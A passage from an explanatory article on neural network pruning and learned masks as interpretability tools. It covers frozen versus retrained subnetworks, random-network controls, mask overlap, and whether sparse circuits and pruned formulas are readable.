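| Both | 0 + 0.2 = **0.2** | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
| One | 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 | 0 + 0.1 = **0.1** |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and each feeds the output with a weight of 0.5. If the weights are frozen, dropping either neuron halves the output, so the best mask keeps both. Retraining can raise the remaining weight from 0.5 to 1, so one neuron is then enough.

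The frozen mask therefore makes the computation look larger than it is, and the error can grow with the number of copies. If ten identical neurons each supplied a tenth of the output, the best frozen mask at λ = 0.1 would keep five of them, while a retrained network would still need only one.

The retrained subnetwork has the opposite fault of hiding the redundancy. Its diagram shows everything depending on a single neuron. Someone who relied on that diagram would expect losing this neuron to cause an error of 1, but in the original network it causes an error of only 0.25.

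Joint training has the same best solution as retraining but may not reach it. If deterministic gates start equal, the two neurons receive identical gradients at every step, so training keeps both neurons or removes both. Random gates break this symmetry because a sampled mask can open one gate and close the other.

Paganini and Forde (2020), in *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks*, observed something like the growth from 0.5 to 1 in real networks. They pruned LeNet, a small digit-recognition network, and rewound it to its initial weights after every round. In the fully connected layers, the surviving weights ended each round larger as pruning removed more connections, probably to replace the lost signal. But the most accurate pruning methods were also those whose weights changed least from round to round. Retraining can therefore lead back to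 similar weights, although similar weights need not do the same job in a smaller network.

The example also depends on how one measures performance. Suppose the network chooses between two classes by the sign of its output. One frozen neuron produces half the output, which has the same sign as the whole, so that neuron alone gives full accuracy. A frozen mask that only has to preserve accuracy can therefore hide redundancy too.

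### Masks that create a function

Freezing the weights is not enough to make a subnetwork a good description, because deleting connections can change what a network computes. Suppose the output neuron of a trained network receives x1 through one connection and x2 through two others, whose weights cancel:

y = x1 + x2 − x2.

The full network outputs x1 and ignores x2, but a mask that deletes the last connection leaves a network that outputs x1 + x2. Someone who trained the mask on addition would find a two-connection subnetwork that adds the inputs perfectly, even though the full network does not add them.

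Zhou and colleagues measured how accurate a network can become by selecting weights without training them. They froze networks at their random initial weights and gave each weight a trainable probability of being kept. Without a mask, or with a random one, such a network scores about 10% on MNIST, which is chance. The table shows the accuracy with other masks, at the best density for each method.

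| Network and task | Mask taken from a trained copy | Learned mask | Learned mask with rescaling | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Six-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

To make the masks in the first column of results, Zhou and colleagues trained a copy of the network and kept the weights that ended up large without changing sign. They then applied the mask to the untrained weights. The rescaling in the third column multiplies the weights in each layer by a single number, the layer's total number of weights divided by the number kept, which restores the strength of the signal. With this rescaling, choosing a mask worked as well on MNIST as training the weights.

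In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) extended the result to ImageNet with Edge-Popup, the score-based method that later failed to recover planted networks. They gave every weight in a layer the same size and a random sign, and kept 30% of the weights. In a Wide ResNet-50, the subnetwork had 20.6 million weights and reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the subnetwork reached 68.6%, compared with 76.1% for the full trained network.

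The results of Ramanujan and colleagues also indicate when this danger is greatest. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was highest when the mask kept 30% to 70% of the weights. They attribute this to the number of possible masks, which is largest when half the weights remain. Widening the network while the mask kept the same number of weights also raised accuracy, because there were more weights to choose from.

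Even when a readable subnetwork keeps very few weights, the choice of which weights to keep could in principle carry enough information to specify the whole function. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to keep 10 weights out of 1,000, but only about 1.8 × 10^19 functions that take six binary inputs and output 0 or 1, since each is a list of 64 answers. Most masks would compute nothing useful, and many functions would have no mask. But the masks that Sreenivasan and colleagues learned for untrained networks worked well even when they kept only 1.4% of the weights.

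Selection can build a function without deleting any connections. The method in *Slot Machines* (2021) chooses one of several fixed random values for each connection. Lenet-300-100 reached 97.0% accuracy on MNIST with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight.

### Masks on trained networks

A mask on a trained network could reveal what the network learned in training, create something new, or do some of each. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) used masks on frozen weights to study whether networks divide their work into separate parts, and tried several ways to rule out that the masks were creating something new.

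The researchers trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights, and learned a mask for one part of the task. Each weight starts with a 90% probability of being kept. At every step, the method samples a gate of 0 or 1 for each weight. The gates are binary so that the mask cannot rescale the frozen weights. Gradients pass through the gates with the straight-through estimator, while a penalty lowers the probabilities. The final mask keeps the weights whose probability exceeds 50%.

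A feedforward network had to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. With the mask for addition, it scored 100% on addition and 0% on multiplication, and it usually added the numbers on multiplication problems. With the mask for multiplication, it scored 100% on multiplication and 1% on addition.

Another network had to do two additions, a + b and c + d, with different inputs and outputs for each. With only the weights kept by the mask for the first pair, it scored 100% on that pair and 1% on the second. Csordás and colleagues then inverted the mask, deleting the weights it had kept and restoring the rest. The network now scored 20% on the first pair and 94% on the second. It had apparently learned addition twice, in mostly separate weights.

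To check that the method could detect shared weights, they copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, which made the two pairs indistinguishable in the hidden layers. The masks for the two additions then shared almost all their hidden weights, as expected.

Csordás and colleagues also addressed supermasks directly, by masking only the earlier or later layers, about half of each network. If masking had created a new computation, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a large feedforward network for double addition with its early layers masked, but accuracy fell only slightly in a smaller version of that network. This is good evidence that the masks mostly preserved the original operations. Running the same procedure on an untrained network, as a direct control, would make it stronger.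 In place of that control, they argue that a trained network's subnetworks are already tuned to the task, so the mask does best by selecting them.

Another of their experiments found redundancy like that of the two-neuron example, this time in a trained network. They inverted the masks for double addition in the hidden layers only, and left the input and output layers whole. The network still scored around 90% on the addition whose hidden weights they had deleted, so it contained at least one backup copy of that computation. When they applied the full-task mask to the input and output layers, a feedforward network scored only 7%, evidently because that mask had cut connections the backup needed. Frozen-weight masking can hide redundancy when one copy is enough to give the right answer, and it did so here.

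Redundancy can also make random gates fail altogether. In a network that translates commands into actions, so many connections from the input were interchangeable that each had a low probability of being open, and the 50% cutoff deleted the entire layer. For example, if any one of ten connections is enough and each is open 30% of the time, at least one is open in 97% of samples, but the final mask keeps none. Csordás and colleagues avoided this by shrinking the input representation.

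Their study of image classifiers is harder to interpret. They trained a mask on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, and accuracy on that class dropped by 40 to 60%, which they attribute to the removal of weights used only for that class. But if the missing class is cats, training favors removing cat detectors for two reasons. Keeping them increases the penalty, and they sometimes cause the network to mistake a dog for a cat. The mask could therefore be suppressing the missing class as well as removing weights that the other classes don't need.

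### The random-network control

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, ran the control that Csordás and colleagues left out. They wanted to know which linguistic tasks BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, had learned. Researchers usually train a small extra network, called a probe, on BERT's internal values, but the probe may learn the task itself. Cao, Sanh and Rush instead put hard-concrete gates on BERT's neurons, froze its weights, and trained only the gates and a final classification layer.

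They repeated the procedure on a BERT with new random weights in its encoder, the part that relates words to one another, and on a BERT with random weights throughout. The table compares the scores with those of an ordinary probe with one hidden layer.

| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Random encoder | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech | Probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
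| Grammatical dependencies | Mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Grammatical dependencies | Probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names of people and places | Mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names of people and places | Probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

A mask on the trained encoder scores 93.4 for parts of speech, but a mask on a random encoder scores 87.5, so only about six points depend on what the encoder learned. For dependencies, the difference is 33 points, which is much stronger evidence that the encoder had learned them.

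Cao and colleagues conclude that masks are better than probes at finding what a model has learned and worse at learning the task themselves. Their results support the first claim on all three tasks. The second is less clear, since the mask scored lower than the probe in only three of the six comparisons on random networks. However, the gap in scores between the trained model and the random encoder was wider for the mask on every task.

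The control also showed that very small subnetworks can be misleading. With a penalty 125 times as strong, the random encoder scored higher than the trained one on parts of speech (86.1 against 84.9) and on names (57.6 against 50.7). Cao and colleagues attributed this to excessive pruning. Someone who keeps raising λ to find the smallest subnetwork can therefore reach a point where the result is no longer evidence about training.

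A mask with fewer gates is less able to create abilities that the original network lacked. With one gate for each of BERT's 72 large weight matrices, the masks still scored well on parts of speech and dependencies. The locations of the surviving weights were further evidence that the masks found abilities already in the trained model. In that model, the subnetworks for parts of speech were concentrated in the lowest layers of the three tasks, followed by those for dependencies and then names. In the random encoder, the surviving weights were spread evenly across the layers.

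Cao and colleagues compared their learned masks only with probes and with fine-tuning the whole model, so their study doesn't show that learned masks describe a network better than magnitude pruning does. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applies their method with gates rounded to 0 or 1 at test time, which removes the problem of fractional gates.

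### Whether the answer is unique

If two equally good masks keep different weights, neither is the only explanation of the network. The similarity of two masks is usually measured as the number of weights that both keep, divided by the number that at least one keeps. Two random masks that each keep a fraction d of the weights score about d/(2 − d), which is 5% when d is 10% but 82% when d is 90%. The same score is therefore much stronger evidence of agreement beyond chance when the masks are sparse.

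Csordás and colleagues measured the overlap between masks learned with different random seeds on CIFAR-10. They trained ten small networks, chose ten pairs of classes for each, and learned two masks per pair. The mean overlap was 93.3%. Two masks of 50 connections with this overlap would share about 48, so the choice of connections depended little on the seed.

However, a repeatable result is not necessarily unique. Magnitude pruning without retraining gives the same mask every time because it only sorts fixed weights by absolute value. Two runs of a learned mask can also converge to the same local optimum and miss the same smaller subnetwork.

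Comparing different methods is a harder test. Paganini and Forde pruned LeNet with several methods, starting each from the same initial weights. Methods that removed whole channels by different measures of size reached similar accuracy with little or no overlap between their masks. But deleting channels at random worked almost as well, giving 94.0% accuracy in the fifth round, compared with 95.0% and 95.1% for the two main measures. The low overlap is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the network contains many good subnetworks. If almost any channels will do, there is little reason to expect different methods to keep the same ones.

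With the same pruning rule and seed, rewinding the weights and fine-tuning them also gave clearly different masks, despite similar accuracy, and the difference between the masks grew with each round. Someone who used IMP to explain a network would get a different subnetwork depending on a setting that has nothing to do with the original network. Paganini and Forde did not test learned L0 masks, so their results do not show whether those would agree with the masks from magnitude pruning.

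None of these comparisons works between networks trained from different initial weights. The neurons in a hidden layer can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing the output, so two networks could carry out identical computations with masks that do not overlap. One would have to match the neurons first or compare the finished diagrams.

### Which controls each method needs

Three controls check for different ways a subnetwork can misrepresent the original network. Running the same search on an untrained network measures how well masking can perform the task without trained weights. Comparing the subnetwork with a random mask of equal size shows whether the choice of weights matters. Comparing outputs on individual inputs shows whether the subnetwork matches the original, including its errors.

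| Method | Same search on a random network | Random mask of equal size | Agreement on individual outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, frozen weights | Essential | Useful, but easy to beat | Essential |
| Magnitude cut, frozen weights | Less important, since the ranking never uses the loss directly | Essential | Essential |
| Joint training | Uninformative, since the weights learn the task anyway | Essential, with the weights trained for as long | Essential, but cannot show that the mechanism is the same |
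| IMP with retraining | Uninformative, for the same reason | Essential, with the same retraining | Essential, but cannot show that the mechanism is the same |

A random mask should keep the same number of weights in each layer as the mask it is compared with. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) shows why. Shuffling masks within each layer did not lower accuracy when the masks had been chosen before training by magnitude, SNIP or SynFlow. Those methods had found useful densities for the layers, but not useful individual connections. Shuffling did lower accuracy for masks chosen after training had begun. The comparison is also a stronger test at low densities. In Paganini and Forde's experiments with LeNet, deleting the smallest weights gave scores of 97.6% in the fifth round and 96.5% in the tenth, while deleting random weights gave 93.8% and 11.3%.

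Equal accuracy doesn't show that two networks agree on individual outputs. Two networks that each score 95% can disagree on up to 10% of inputs, if their errors fall on different inputs. Paganini and Forde found that their pruned networks did make different mistakes. Late in pruning, averaging the predictions of three networks gave 95.7% accuracy, while the best of the three scored 94.7% alone. Two full networks trained from different seeds also disagree on some inputs, so the comparison needs their disagreement rate as a baseline. It also helps to train a mask over frozen weights to match the original network's outputs instead of the correct answers, because a mask trained on the correct answers can lower its loss by correcting the original's mistakes.

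On a small logical task, the original network may be right on every possible input. Any subnetwork that is also always right then gives the same outputs, even if it computes them differently, so the random-network control matters more. Another test is to damage both networks in the same place and compare the effects. In the example with two identical neurons, the retrained subnetwork matches the original on every input, and only deleting the neuron they share reveals the difference.

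## Whether a smaller subnetwork is easier to read

A subnetwork can match the original network in every test and still be impossible to understand. Some researchers have hoped since the early 1990s that pruning would make networks more interpretable, but *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes the progress as limited. It is also unclear what would count as success. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) finds that papers on discovering equations from data emphasise interpretability but leave its meaning vague. Researchers who prune networks have looked for at least three different things:

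- **Concepts.** Single neurons respond to things that people have names for, such as a wheel or a quotation mark.
- **Wiring.** The surviving connections show a structure, such as a neuron that sees only one patch of an image, or separate groups of neurons for separate jobs.
- **Formulas.** Someone can write the whole network down as a short equation.

A network can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a neuron that responds only to dogs may depend on thousands of connections, and a short formula may contain terms that don't correspond to any recognizable concept.

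### Neurons that match concepts

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested whether IMP changes the number of neurons that match human concepts. Pruning might remove unnecessary weights and reveal a simpler function, or it might force the concepts into fewer weights and make them less distinct. They pruned a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet by 20% per round and reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training.

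To score the network, they used a method called network dissection on 2,048 units in its last group of layers (a unit here is one convolutional channel). The method marks the parts of each image where a unit is unusually active, and compares them with the parts that people have labelled with a concept:

score = (area in both) / (area in either).

A unit counts as interpretable if its score for some concept is above 0.05, which is a lenient threshold. Suppose the active area and the labelled area each cover 100 pixels and overlap in 10. The score is 10/190, or 0.053, so the unit passes even though it misses 90% of the concept.

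Pruning did not make units more interpretable at any stage in the three networks that Frankle and Bau trained. In all three, the number of interpretable units stayed about the same until 16.8% of the weights were left, and then gradually declined. Accuracy began to fall at the same point. The number of different concepts followed the same pattern, and concepts for whole objects and scenes were the most likely to disappear.

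With 11% of the weights left, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before. So a little over half of the originally interpretable units kept their concept. It is hard to tell how much of this change came from pruning without the same figures for full networks retrained from the same early weights.

Network dissection scores a unit only by when it is active, not by its connections. At a density of 16.8%, a unit with 500 incoming weights would keep about 84 of them, and its score would not reflect the difference. The experiment therefore shows that IMP left the concepts about as recognisable as before, but not whether a person could more easily follow how the network computes them. ResNet-50 still has about four million weights at that density, too many for anyone to trace. Frankle and Bau add that removing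 whole filters, or fine-tuning instead of rewinding, might give different results.

### Wiring that shows a structure

The connections a mask keeps should be compared with those that random pruning would keep. Suppose a neuron in a fully connected network keeps 10 of its 784 connections to a 28 × 28 image, and all ten lie within one 5 × 5 patch. The chance of this happening if the ten were kept at random is less than one in a trillion. Such a local filter would be strong evidence that the mask reflects the fact that neighbouring pixels in images are related.

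Separate groups of neurons are weaker evidence, because any network splits into disconnected groups once few enough connections remain. Sixty neurons joined by 40 connections must form at least 20 groups, whichever connections remain. A claim that pruning has revealed modules therefore needs a comparison with equally sparse random masks.

Even modules that pass this comparison may not correspond to separate computations. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning made the weights of a vision transformer, a type of image model, more modular, but not its computation. Csordás and colleagues tested for separate computations more directly by deleting the weights for one of two additions and checking whether the network could still do the other.

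### Circuits that people have read by hand

Gao and colleagues come closest to showing that a person can read a pruned network in full. They used both families of methods, pruning by weight size during training and with learned gates afterwards.

They trained Transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In most models, the fraction of nonzero weights fell steadily over the first half of training, reaching about 0.1% in the sparsest ones. Unlike IMP, this method takes a single training run, and the optimiser keeps updating every weight, so a weight that was set to zero can become nonzero again.

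With the weights frozen, they learned a separate mask for each task. The mask has one gate per node, where a node is a neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads, writes or passes on information. Throughout training, each gate is exactly 1 (open) if its trainable parameter is positive and exactly 0 (closed) otherwise. To compute gradients, the method uses the slope of a sigmoid in place of the gate's own slope. A closed gate fixes its node at the node's average value instead of at zero.

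Gao and colleagues applied the same mask learning to dense models that predicted Python code about equally well. At any given task loss, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in the dense ones. A learned mask alone was not enough to make a dense model readable, and they say that the masks of Cao and colleagues also left circuits too large to interpret directly. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

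The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and read them by hand. All three rely on attention heads, which copy information from earlier symbols in the text to the current one. A head's query and key channels determine where it copies from, and its value channels determine what it copies. In the circuit that closes strings, for instance, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there, which determines which mark should close the string.

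| Task | Parts in the explanation | Connections from those parts to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Counting nested brackets | 6 channels | 283 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |

The last column matters to anyone who wants to trace a circuit without knowing the task in advance. Gao and colleagues are optimistic about doing this for the string circuit but expect it to be difficult for the other two. The bracket explanation leaves out 59 attention channels and neurons, which have another 1,217 connections, so the size of a hand-drawn circuit depends partly on what its readers decided to omit.

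The bracket circuit nevertheless passed a demanding test. According to the explanation, the model detects open brackets, averages the detector over all the preceding text, and treats a high average as a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 100 symbols they give only 0.02. If the explanation is right, the model should treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues tested the unpruned model, and it made this mistake. It also failed when a comment before a flat list contained an unmatched bracket. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting new mistakes is better evidence of understanding than the number of connections in the diagram.

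Individual weights also seem easier to explain in weight-sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports explanations for a far larger share of weights in these models than in dense ones.

### Formulas that fit on a page

In physics and engineering, a readable model is often one written as an equation. *Towards Rapid Constitutive Model Discovery from Multi-Modal Data* (2026) notes that interpretable models of materials often have a functional form that people can examine. Researchers can also generate data from a known law and check whether pruning recovers it, a test that is rarely possible for image or language models.

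Singh, Padmanabha and colleagues (2026), in *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification*, generated such data for the energy stored in a stretched, rubber-like material. Three numbers describe the deformation. I1 is the sum of the squared stretches along three axes, I2 is the sum of the products of each pair of squared stretches, and J is the new volume divided by the old. The law behind the data has one term for each:

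energy = −94.3·log(1 − (I1 − 3)/77.9) − 1.81·log(I2/3) + 1.21·(½(J² − 1) − log J).

Their network had two hidden layers of 30 neurons and roughly 1,170 parameters, each with a hard-concrete gate. They sampled the gates only on the first pass of training, then switched to the 2017 test-time rule, which adds no noise, so they trained and tested the same network. But without noise, a closed gate cannot reopen, so deletions are as permanent as in IMP.

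In the main experiment, with 10% noise in the measured stresses, 15 coefficients survived. With sp(x) = log(1 + e^x), a smooth version of ReLU, the network reduces to four neurons and an output:

- h = sp(0.400·I1 − 0.420·J)
- A = sp(0.723·h − 1.024·I2 − 2.010·J + 1.071)
- B = sp(2.181·h − 0.789·I2)
- C = sp(0.617·I2)
- energy = 0.594·I1 + 0.452·J + 1.879·A + 1.440·B + 0.382·C − 4.193

This formula fits well. For a block stretched along one axis to 0.6, 1.2 or 1.4 times its length, it gives an energy within 6% of the true value. But it is not the law that produced the data. In the true law every term depends on a single input, whereas h mixes I1 with J, and A and B each mix all three. Comparing the slopes of the energy in the unstretched material shows how misleading this can be:

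| Input | Slope in the true law | Slope in the learned formula |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | 1.21 | 1.07 |
| I2 | −0.60 | −0.49 |
| J | 0 | −0.20 |

Someone reading the learned formula would conclude that J has an effect of its own here, which it does not have in the true law. The measurements cannot correct this, because the stress at rest depends only on a combination of the slopes:

stress = 2 × (slope for I1 + 2 × slope for I2 + ½ × slope for J).

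Both columns give zero, apart from rounding. The network could not have recovered the exact law because it cannot take the logarithm of an input. It could still have kept the three inputs in separate neurons, which would have shown that they do not interact. *Sparse Constitutive Neural Networks for Hyperelasticity* (2026) notes more generally that the parameters of a physically constrained network may not reveal which inputs interact.

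The form of the formula also varied. In three further experiments with the same law but different noise, Singh and colleagues obtained formulas with 14, 17 and 18 coefficients. The longest contains two nearly identical neurons, sp(−1.347·I2) and sp(−1.345·I2). Merging them would remove two coefficients and hardly change the output. These formulas are short enough to print and use in an engineering simulation, but they do not explain the material.

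Another approach is to put the gates on a dictionary of simple terms instead of on a network's weights. Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues (2025), in *Interconnection and Damping Assignment Passivity-Based Control Using Sparse Neural ODEs*, designed a controller for a tiny capacitor with a moving plate. It involves seven unknown functions of the plate's position q, its momentum p and the charge Q. Using all products of these variables up to the fourth order gives 35 candidate terms per function, or 245 in total. After training with an L0 penalty, 20 terms remained in a controller that moves the plate to a chosen position, and 11 in one that makes it oscillate. The energy function of the oscillating system is just

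2.01 + 2.24·q − 1.72·Q².

There was no known law to recover here, so the formulas have to be judged by whether they are useful. Botteghi and colleagues used them to calculate that the worst small disturbance grows by 8% per oscillation, which would roughly double it in ten oscillations. In simulation, the motion stayed regular for about ten oscillations before it visibly drifted. A dense network has derivatives too, so that calculation does not strictly need a short formula. The printed terms do make one flaw easy to spot. The energy-loss terms should never be negative, but one of them is −0.0175, so it adds a little energy.

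A dictionary only works if it contains suitable terms. When Botteghi and Fasel trained controllers to balance a pendulum, a dictionary of polynomials worked about as well as a neural network, but one with only sines and cosines did not suit the task. They also put gates on an ordinary three-layer network that predicts the pendulum's motion, but they gave no formula for it and did not report how many weights survived. Their published training code applies the penalty only to the first layer, so there was little to make the other two sparse.

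### When fewer weights do not help

The same number of connections can be easy or hard to read depending on how many neurons share them. Suppose a network with binary inputs has 48 connections, and someone wants to work out what each neuron computes by listing every combination of its inputs:

| Arrangement of 48 connections | Combinations per neuron | Combinations in total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 neurons, each with 3 inputs and 1 output | 8 | 96 |
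| 4 neurons, each with 11 inputs and 1 output | 2,048 | 8,192 |

The arrangement with more neurons is much easier to check, and the results of Gao and colleagues suggest the same. When they widened their models but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, each neuron had fewer connections, the circuits became smaller, and the models predicted code better. Training on more data also improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

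Having many neurons does not make a network easier to read when none of them is meaningful alone. A network can approximate x² with 20 ReLU neurons, each with one incoming and one outgoing weight. Each neuron is trivial to describe, since it adds one bend to a curve, but a reader who went through all 20 descriptions might never notice that the curve is a parabola. It would be better to plot the combined output and treat the group as one unit.

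The opposite problem arises when one neuron does several jobs. Suppose two features A and B never occur together in the training data, and the network must report each on its own output. A single channel can carry both:

h = A − B, with outputs max(0, h) and max(0, −h).

This takes four weights and one channel, and separate channels would also take four weights. A penalty on the number of weights is therefore the same for both designs, while a penalty on the number of neurons or channels is lower for the shared channel, which is harder to read. Someone who labelled h as a detector for A would be wrong whenever B occurred, and if A and B occurred together, the network would detect neither. Sharing is less of a problem when the two features belong to one concept, as with the neuron in the string circuit that is positive for double quotation marks and negative for single ones.

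Gao and colleagues still found harmful sharing in their sparse models, especially on more complex tasks. Several nodes represented a concept together, and those nodes also had other functions. Some nodes, as in the bracket circuit, encoded information in how strongly they were active, so explaining only when such a node is active leaves out part of what it represents.

### Gates on weights and gates on neurons

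The choice of what to gate matters because gating whole neurons can leave connections the network doesn't need. In a network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 30 neurons and one output, neuron gates might keep four neurons in each hidden layer. The diagram would then have only eight hidden nodes, but it would keep all 60 connections among the remaining nodes: 40 into the first hidden layer, 16 between the hidden layers and 4 into the output. If each neuron in the first hidden layer needs only three of its inputs and each in the second needs only two, 24 connections would be enough.

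Weight gates can find those 24 connections, but a penalty that counts only weights does nothing to gather them into few neurons. It might just as well keep 24 connections spread over 15 neurons. One could instead charge for both:

loss + λ1 × (open weights) + λ2 × (neurons with any open weight).

This adds a second setting to tune. A simpler procedure is to remove neurons first and then prune the connections between those that remain. Sixty connections are few enough to test one at a time, with retraining after each deletion if necessary.

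Gao and colleagues removed individual weights during training and whole nodes afterwards. This order suited them because one sparse model had to serve 20 tasks, each with its own mask. They masked nodes because it was computationally simpler, but they say that pruning connections directly would be ideal. In a dense model, a mask that keeps a node also keeps all its connections to other surviving nodes. Most of those connections were already zero in their sparse models, so node masks could produce a diagram with only nine connections.

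### Cleaning up after pruning

Pruning individual weights often leaves neurons that receive no input or send no output. These dead neurons don't affect accuracy, but their remaining connections still appear in the count and the diagram.

The methods differ in how well they remove these connections on their own. Once a neuron has no outgoing connections, its incoming weights get no gradient from the loss. Under IMP with rewinding, those weights keep their initial values in every round unless weight decay shrinks them, so large ones can survive for many rounds. Hard-concrete gates on such weights tend to close, because each open gate adds to the penalty without reducing the loss. In CS, where λ is usually negligible, the gates stay roughly where they were when the neuron lost its last outgoing connection.

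Preventing dead neurons during training can also clutter a network. In their main training procedure, Gao and colleagues kept at least four nonzero weights in every neuron. This made the models' predictions slightly worse, and Gao and colleagues are unsure whether they would do it again, since it may keep irrelevant neurons alive.

It is safer to clean up afterwards. Suppose a ReLU network has inputs x1 and x2, first-layer neurons h1 to h3, second-layer neurons k1 to k3 and an output y, and pruning has left ten connections:

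- x1 and x2 into h1, h1 into k1, and k1 into y.
- x1 and x2 into h3, and h3 into k1. The incoming weights and bias of h3 are exactly twice those of h1.
- x1 into h2, and h2 into k2, which has no outgoing connection.
- k3 into y, with nothing going into k3.

Four steps simplify this network without changing its output for any input:

1. Delete neurons that have no outgoing connections, and repeat until none are left. Deleting k2 leaves h2 without an outgoing connection, so h2 goes as well. Eight connections remain.
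2. Fold neurons that have no incoming connections into the biases of the neurons they feed, as Lastruccio and colleagues do. This removes k3 and leaves seven connections.
3. Merge neurons that are positive multiples of each other. Since h3 always equals 2·h1, one can double its outgoing weight, add the result to the outgoing weight of h1, and delete h3. Four connections remain.
4. Bypass ReLU neurons whose input is never negative, because they only multiply and add. If the weight from h1 to k1 and the bias of k1 are both positive, h1 can connect directly to y. Three connections remain.

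Sizes reported before such a clean-up therefore can't be compared with sizes reported after it. A method that looks three times worse may only have left in more parts that the clean-up would remove.

Merging needs more care when two neurons are only approximately alike. Gao and colleagues manually merged and rescaled a few apparently redundant nodes in the bracket circuit, but they warn that this can hide superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Two neurons may behave alike on every example of one task but differ on other inputs, so a reader should compare them on a wide range of inputs before merging them.
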